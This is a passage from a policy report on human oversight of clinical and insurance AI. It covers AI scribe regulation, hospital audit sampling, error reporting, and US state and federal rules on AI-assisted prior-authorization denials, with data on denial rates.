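These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively, so nobody can yet measure the effect of Article 14.

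Awareness may not be enough, because training in how to evaluate AI output did not protect the physicians in the Pakistani trial from faulty advice. The duties to make systems understandable and easy to override may do more, but only if clinicians have time to use those features. A regulator could ask a developer for evidence that typical users catch errors, as well as a list of features meant to help them do so.

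Britain has more specific advice on AI scribes. In April 2025, NHS England, which runs the health service in England, published guidance that distinguishes plain transcription from using generative AI to summarise a consultation. Software that summarises is likely to count as a medical device, so the same scribe could be a medical device in England but ordinary documentation software in the United States.

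Classing a scribe as a medical device may protect patients less than it seems to. NHS England expects a scribe that summarises to be in at least the lowest class of device, where manufacturers normally assess their own products. NHS safety standards also require both the supplier and the organisation that uses the scribe to record what could go wrong, how it could harm a patient and how they will reduce the risk. For example, they might record that the scribe could write down the wrong drug, and require doctors to check every prescription against the note. This draws attention to foreseeable errors before the scribe is in use, but a written plan does not show that doctors carry out the check.

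### Testing a tool on the hospital's own records

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an alliance of health systems and technology companies, issued guidance for hospitals on the responsible use of AI. It covers seven areas, including governance, local testing, monitoring, staff training and confidential reporting of safety problems. The guidance is voluntary, so hospitals can ignore it without losing their accreditation.

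Local testing can find problems that a supplier's average results do not show. The San Diego test of a chart summariser, for instance, found that the tool had a tight limit on text. A hospital could also use Stanford's method of checking summaries for facts that doctors chose in advance. The test should include difficult records, such as those with pending scans, changed doses or uncertain diagnoses.

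A good result applies only to the version the hospital tested, and a supplier may later replace the language model or change which notes the software selects. Nonalgorithmic therefore advises hospitals to write the 31 source attributes into their purchase contracts and to require them again with every model update. A large hospital group may be able to insist on this, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and fewer staff to run tests. The loss of a national disclosure rule is therefore likely to affect small rural hospitals most.

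Buyers can also undermine their own tests, as Ontario did by giving accuracy very little weight when it chose AI scribes. A minimum score for accuracy would stop suppliers from making up for poor notes with high scores on other criteria.

### Sampling signed notes

Testing before launch does not show what happens once tired doctors are signing drafts. For that, someone has to compare a random sample of signed notes with their sources. Suppose that 2% of signed discharge summaries contain a serious error. The chance that a sample of 50 includes at least one of them is:

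1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

An audit of 50 summaries would therefore find no errors more than a third of the time, and the hospital might wrongly conclude that the tool was safe. For a 95% chance of including at least one faulty summary, the hospital would need to audit about 150, which would take 25 hours at 10 minutes each. If the auditors recognised only half of the faulty summaries, they would need to check about 300 to have the same chance of finding one.

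If the hospital also keeps the original drafts, it can measure how often the software makes errors and how often doctors miss them. Suppose auditors check 200 drafts and find serious errors in 20, and doctors had signed 12 of those without correcting the errors. The doctors missed 60% of the faulty drafts, and 6% of the signed notes contain serious errors. An audit of the signed notes alone would find the 6% error rate but would not show whether the hospital should improve the software or the review.

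These audits can also catch omissions if the auditor reads the original record. An AI scribe's source is the conversation, so if the supplier deletes the recording as soon as the doctor signs the note, nobody can check the note against it later. A hospital could keep a small random sample of recordings for longer, with patients' consent, though this creates a privacy risk.

### Reporting errors

Staff can also report errors as they find them. Reporting costs less than an audit and can reveal a danger nobody thought to test for. The reports can't be used to calculate an error rate, because staff miss many errors and lack time to report others. A fall in reports might mean that the software has improved or that clinicians have stopped checking it.

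Error reports are most useful when someone pools them. Suppose a chat tool makes a particular dosing error once in every 10,000 uses. A hospital with 1,000 uses a month would see the error about once a year and might dismiss it as an isolated mistake. Across 50 such hospitals, it would occur about five times a month, which is often enough to recognise a pattern and warn the others.

The Department of Veterans Affairs runs the largest integrated health system in the United States. In January 2026, its inspector general reported a preliminary finding that the health system had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve risks from the generative AI chat tools its staff could use in patient care. The inspector general did not measure how often the tools made mistakes. The department's size makes it well placed to measure this, but it would struggle to do so without such a mechanism.

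Clinicians' reports also need supporting records from the software. Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals log which alerts staff override, which outputs they reverse and how long each review takes. The lack of such a log hampered the investigation of the infant's death in Kenya.

### Limiting use and assigning responsibility

A hospital can reduce risk by restricting what a tool may do. It might let a language model draft the account of a patient's operation but take the drugs and doses directly from the prescribing system. It might also block a discharge summary that mentions a pulmonary embolism until the doctor has opened the scan report. Unlike general advice to be careful, these limits do not depend on the doctor's vigilance. However, each limit reduces the time the tool saves, and if there are too many compulsory checks, clinicians may click through them as they do with other warnings.

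Someone also has to be responsible for each kind of failure. Hospitals usually hold the doctor who signs a note responsible for its content. That is reasonable for an error she could catch by checking the record, such as an invented fever, but less so when the software leaves out a negative scan report, because she may not know that the model never received it. The IT staff who configured the software and the supplier who designed it are better placed to prevent that error. If the hospital holds only the doctor responsible, the software may not be fixed and may repeat the error with other patients.

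## What checks apply to insurers' use of AI in coverage decisions?

American insurers may use AI to approve care, but Medicare Advantage rules and a growing number of state laws require a health professional to review denials made on medical grounds. State laws do not protect most people with employer insurance, because federal law exempts plans that employers fund themselves. The laws in California, Texas and Colorado do not set a minimum review time or require insurers to publish how often reviewers overrule the software.

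### Which rules cover which patients

The rules depend on the type of plan. The table draws mainly on KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026).

| Coverage | Source of the rules | What they require |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | CMS regulations and guidance | Decisions that consider the individual patient, and professional review of medical denials |
| Traditional Medicare | Terms of the WISeR pilot, for selected services in six states | A licensed clinician's review of every refusal |
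| Medicaid managed care (private plans for people on low incomes) | Federal rules and state contracts | A denial by "an individual" with suitable expertise; the rules do not mention AI |
| State-regulated insurance | State law | Varies by state |
| Self-funded employer plans | Federal employee-benefits law | A "full and fair" review of every claim |

In a self-funded plan, the employer pays for its workers' care and often hires an insurer to handle the claims. Suppose Mrs Doyle's daughter has such a plan through her job in California. Her insurance card may name a large insurer, but the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA) would probably override California's AI law. If her employer had bought ordinary insurance instead, the state law would apply.

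InsuranceNewsNet's *States try to curtail health insurers’ claim denials, with mixed results* reports that states can regulate coverage for about 90 million people but not for the 156 million in employer plans. The second figure is too high because ERISA exempts only self-funded plans from state insurance regulation, though most workers with employer insurance are in self-funded plans.

The government has not explained what ERISA's requirement of a "full and fair" review means when an insurer uses AI. KFF describes a case in which the Department of Labor accused a large claims administrator of denying claims in bulk without assessing each patient's medical need. The case, which may not have involved AI, ended in a settlement that set up a fund for patients, so no court decided how much human review ERISA requires.

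### The Medicare Advantage rule

Under CMS regulations from 2023 and guidance from 2024, a Medicare Advantage insurer cannot rely on an algorithm that ignores the patient's individual circumstances when deciding whether care is medically necessary. A health professional must also review any denial for lack of medical necessity. The insurer therefore cannot end Mrs Doyle's rehabilitation just because similar patients went home after 16 days. A care coordinator may still use the prediction to plan her discharge or choose a review date, which is how UnitedHealth Group says its coordinators use nH Predict.

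It is less clear what counts as considering a patient's circumstances. A tool can use Mrs Doyle's age, diagnosis and walking ability and still return only an average for patients like her. An insurer could argue that this is enough. Her doctor could reply that the average leaves out what makes her different, such as the stairs at home she cannot yet climb. The doctor's reading fits the purpose of the rule better, but an outsider cannot check whether the insurer complied without knowing what the reviewer looked at.

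CMS also proposed rules in 2024 on bias and discrimination in these insurers' AI, but the Trump administration did not adopt them.

### How state laws differ

Nine states had laws on AI in coverage decisions by April 2026, according to a KFF count reported by Digital Health Insights (2026). Colorado and Georgia have since enacted their own. The table compares three laws: California's *SB 1120* (AGORA, 2024); SB 815, which the Texas Legislature passed in 2025; and Colorado's *House Bill 26-1139* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), which takes effect in January 2027.

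| | California | Texas | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must decide a denial | A licensed physician or other licensed professional competent in the clinical issues | A person; software may not make a denial "wholly or partly" | A licensed or regulated professional must review and approve it |
| What the insurer must disclose | Its use and oversight of AI, to regulators and to anyone who asks | The reasons, clinical basis and criteria for a denial, but not the use of AI | Where it uses AI and how people oversee it, to regulators only |
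| Whether regulators may inspect the tool | Yes | Yes, at any time | No express right, but the insurer must keep audit logs |
| Penalty | A fine for each failure | A sanction, a fine or an order to stop | None of its own |

The Texas penalties come from a general provision on such reviews (Counsel Stack, *Texas § 4201.603*, 2026). In California, a wilful violation of the state's health plan law is also a crime (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1120*, 2024). SB 1120 does not set the size of the fines, and InsuranceNewsNet reports that large insurers can easily absorb state fines.

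Whether software may recommend a denial could depend on a law's exact wording. Colorado prohibits denials that rest "solely" on AI output, so software may recommend a denial if a professional reviews and approves it. Texas law appears stricter because it bars software from "partly" making a denial, but it is unclear whether that covers a recommendation that a doctor approves. An earlier draft, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815*, would have barred software from suggesting or recommending a denial. The final law omits those words, so an insurer could argue that legislators meant to allow recommendations.

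California's SB 1120 also forbids software to delay care on grounds of medical necessity, but it does not specify whether this covers software that sends a request to a slower human queue. The insurer has up to five business days to decide an ordinary request and 72 hours for an urgent one. These periods start only when the insurer has the information it reasonably needs, so a request can wait much longer if records are missing.

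The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026), in force since June 2026, requires denial notices to give the credentials, board certifications and specialty of the professional who oversaw the decision. A surgeon could then see, for example, that an eye specialist had refused rehabilitation after a hip operation. The state can audit an insurer's policies for using AI, whereas California's law allows inspection of the AI tool itself.

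A patient who knows the reviewer's specialty may still not know that software recommended the denial. Becker's Payer Issues' *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) reports that Alabama has required insurers since October to disclose when they use AI in reviews, and that Utah will require this from January. A sentence in the denial letter would be much more useful to a patient than a general notice on the insurer's website.

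Many states without a specific law have issued guidance. KFF reports that at least 25 have adopted guidance based on a model from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners. Under this guidance, regulators can ask insurers how they tested and audited their AI. In a survey by the association, 84% of 93 insurers used AI or machine learning. That figure covers many tasks, including disease management, so it does not show how many insurers use AI to assess requests for care.

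### Federal efforts to limit state laws

The Trump administration wants Congress to override state AI laws that it considers "cumbersome", but Congress had not done so by May 2026. Republicans had tried and failed to include a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in the 2025 budget law. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

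The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* argues that an executive order cannot override state laws in this way, although the threat of a lawsuit pressures states. The administration's later proposal to Congress would preserve general state laws that prevent fraud and protect consumers. KFF considers it an open question whether the federal government can override state consumer protections in this area.

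States have continued to legislate, often with support from both parties. Washington's law passed unanimously, and the Texas House passed that state's law by 116 votes to 13. Colorado's governor signed its law in June 2026, six months after the executive order.

A law that does not mention AI may be harder to override. According to the American Medical Association, Arizona dropped the AI provisions from an earlier draft of its law. The law now requires the insurer's medical director to review each medical denial individually and not to rely solely on recommendations "from any other source". This applies to recommendations from colleagues as well as software, so the law is difficult to describe as an AI regulation.

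### What "a clinician decides" requires

A clinician can sign a denial without doing much to decide it. Washington Senate Democrats' *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law* (2026) reports that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 through an algorithm-based process, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. In total, that would take:

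300,000 × 1.2 seconds = 360,000 seconds = 100 hours

Clinicians took 7 minutes 8 seconds to read a simulated general-practice record. At that rate, Cigna's doctors would have needed about 36,000 hours to review the claims. Some claims need less reading, for instance because the plan plainly excludes the service, but nobody can assess a patient's medical need in 1.2 seconds. A minimum time per case would be easy to evade, since a reviewer could leave a file open while doing something else. But if regulators could see how long each review took, they could at least spot an average as low as Cigna's.

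The reviewer also needs the patient's records, not just the software's summary. California and Washington require reviewers to consider the patient's history and the treating doctor's recommendation, but neither state's requirement expressly prevents them from getting this information from an AI summary. If the summary leaves out a therapist's note that a patient cannot climb stairs, the reviewer may carefully consider everything on the screen and still reach the wrong decision. A bill in the Louisiana Legislature is clearer, as it would require a physician who "personally reviewed the medical record" to sign each denial.

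Arizona requires reviewers to use independent judgement, but this helps only if they can disagree with the software without risking their jobs. STAT reported that naviHealth disciplined care coordinators whose patients' stays did not match the software's predictions closely enough. The California, Texas and Colorado laws do not mention targets for matching predictions, so an insurer could have a licensed professional approve every denial while judging her performance by how often she agrees with the software.

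A record of how often reviewers overrule the software would help regulators detect reviewers who accept whatever it recommends, but regulators would need a comparison to interpret that record. Suppose the software flags 1,000 requests as not meeting the criteria, and reviewers approve 20 of them anyway. The software may be accurate, or the reviewers may be deferring to it. To find out, the insurer could give a random sample of 200 of the 1,000 requests to other clinicians, who would see the records but not the software's findings.

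If those clinicians approve 30 of the 200, they would probably approve about 150 of the 1,000. The original reviewers approved only 20, so about 130 patients may have lost care because the reviewers saw the software's findings. Clinicians also disagree even without software, so the insurer should have two of them assess some requests independently to measure ordinary disagreement. Colorado's audit logs could help with such a test, but the law does not require insurers to run one.

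### What compulsory disclosure has shown

A 2024 CMS rule requires many insurers to publish how often they deny prior authorization requests. The first figures, for 2025, were due by the end of March 2026. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) analysed them for 14 large insurers with about 71 million members in three markets. The figures below cover non-urgent requests and exclude prescription drugs.

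| Market | Average denial rate | Lowest | Highest | Appealed denials overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | Elevance, 5% | UnitedHealth Group, 17% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | L.A. Care, 2% | Independence Health Group, 23% | 47% |
| Affordable Care Act marketplaces | 18% | GuideWell, 3% | Centene, 25% | 43% |

Hughes (2026), in *Prior authorization denials vary widely among insurers, first-of-its-kind data shows*, emphasises that denial rates range from 2% to 25% overall. The lowest and highest rates come from different markets, so comparing insurers within each market is fairer. Even then, the highest rate in each market is more than three times the lowest.

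Readers cannot tell from the rates whether AI caused the differences, because insurers do not have to report which requests their software assessed or what it recommended. Suppose two insurers each receive 1,000 requests. At one, software recommends 200 denials and clinicians reject 80 of those recommendations. At the other, clinicians work without software and deny 120 requests. Both insurers report a denial rate of 12%.

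Denial rates also depend on how often an insurer requires approval. An insurer that denies 5% of 2,000 requests issues 100 denials, the same number as one that denies 20% of 500. An earlier KFF analysis of Medicare Advantage found that insurers with more requests per member denied a smaller share of them, so the number of denials per member was similar. Insurers did not have to include the number of requests in the new figures, so readers cannot correct for this.

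The same insurer's denial rates can also vary widely between markets. UnitedHealth Group denied 11% of requests in Medicaid, 17% in Medicare Advantage and 21% in the marketplaces. Even if it used the same software in all three, the patients and services would differ. An average can obscure the denial rates for the services that matter most to a particular patient. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) reports that denial rates for some care after a hospital stay are substantially higher than the overall rate. There are no public figures for private employers' self-funded plans.

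The share of appeals that succeed is a poor measure of AI's errors, since an insurer may reverse a denial only because the doctor sent a missing document.

A bill before Congress, the Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act, would require Medicare Advantage insurers to report how many requests they approved or denied through technology such as AI. LeadingAge (2026), which represents non-profit care providers for older people, supports the bill. The figure might reveal little about denials, because an insurer whose clinicians sign every denial could report that it made none through technology. The number of denials that followed an unfavourable finding by the software would be more useful.

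### Insurers' defence and advocates' proposals

Insurers and their contractors argue that AI speeds up approvals and that people make the denials. In 2025, many insurers pledged to have medical professionals review denials involving clinical questions, and a group of them pledged to approve more requests in real time by 2027. KFF found that the median response took about one day in all three markets and thinks technology is probably part of the reason. Some states have accepted the argument for faster approvals. Washington and Colorado expressly allow software to help approve requests, and Georgia's new law allows the use of AI in decisions if a licensed provider reviews and approves any denial, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

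Even if approvals are fast, AI could still play a part in denials, and the median wait can be short even when requests the software does not approve take a long time. In a KFF poll from July 2025, 24% of insured adults said their insurer had delayed their care in the past two years.

The industry also argues that prior authorization is less of a burden than critics claim. According to figures from AHIP, the insurers' trade association, quoted in the blog Awesome Capital (2026), leading insurers have eliminated 11% of prior authorizations, and commercial plans deny 3% of requests for medical services. The 3% denial rate is well below the averages KFF found, but it comes from the industry's own survey and covers a different market.

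Eliminating some approval requirements helps patients, but it may not reduce denials. Suppose an insurer denies 120 of 1,000 requests, then stops requiring approval for services that made up 110 of those requests and were always approved. Its denial rate rises from 12% to 13.5%, although the same 120 patients receive a denial. If it instead drops requirements that often led to denials, both the rate and the number of denials could fall.

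Patient advocates want stronger limits. A white paper from the Center for Health & Democracy Education Fund, presented by Rachel Madley and Zena Wolf in Health Care Uncovered, calls for a ban on AI making "care-altering decisions", an end to the WISeR pilot, and disclosure of insurers' technology suppliers and their access to patients' data. It also cites patent filings by UnitedHealth subsidiaries that describe software that could write a request, deny it, appeal the denial and judge the appeal. Madley and Wolf acknowledge that a patent does not prove anyone uses the technology.

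The effect of such a ban would depend on what counts as a decision. If it covered only final denials, it would add little to existing state laws. If it also covered recommendations, as the early Texas draft did, reviewers would have to judge each case themselves, which would remove one cause of automation bias but take more staff time. If it covered approvals too, patients with straightforward requests would wait longer for no benefit.

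KFF mentions another proposal, under which the FDA would review insurers' algorithms before use, as it does AI in medical devices. This review could reveal how often the software is wrong, which the disclosure rules in the three state laws would not make public. But it would not test whether the people reviewing the software's recommendations have the time and freedom to correct its errors. Madley and Wolf argue that regulating algorithms is not enough, because insurers profit from denying and delaying care.
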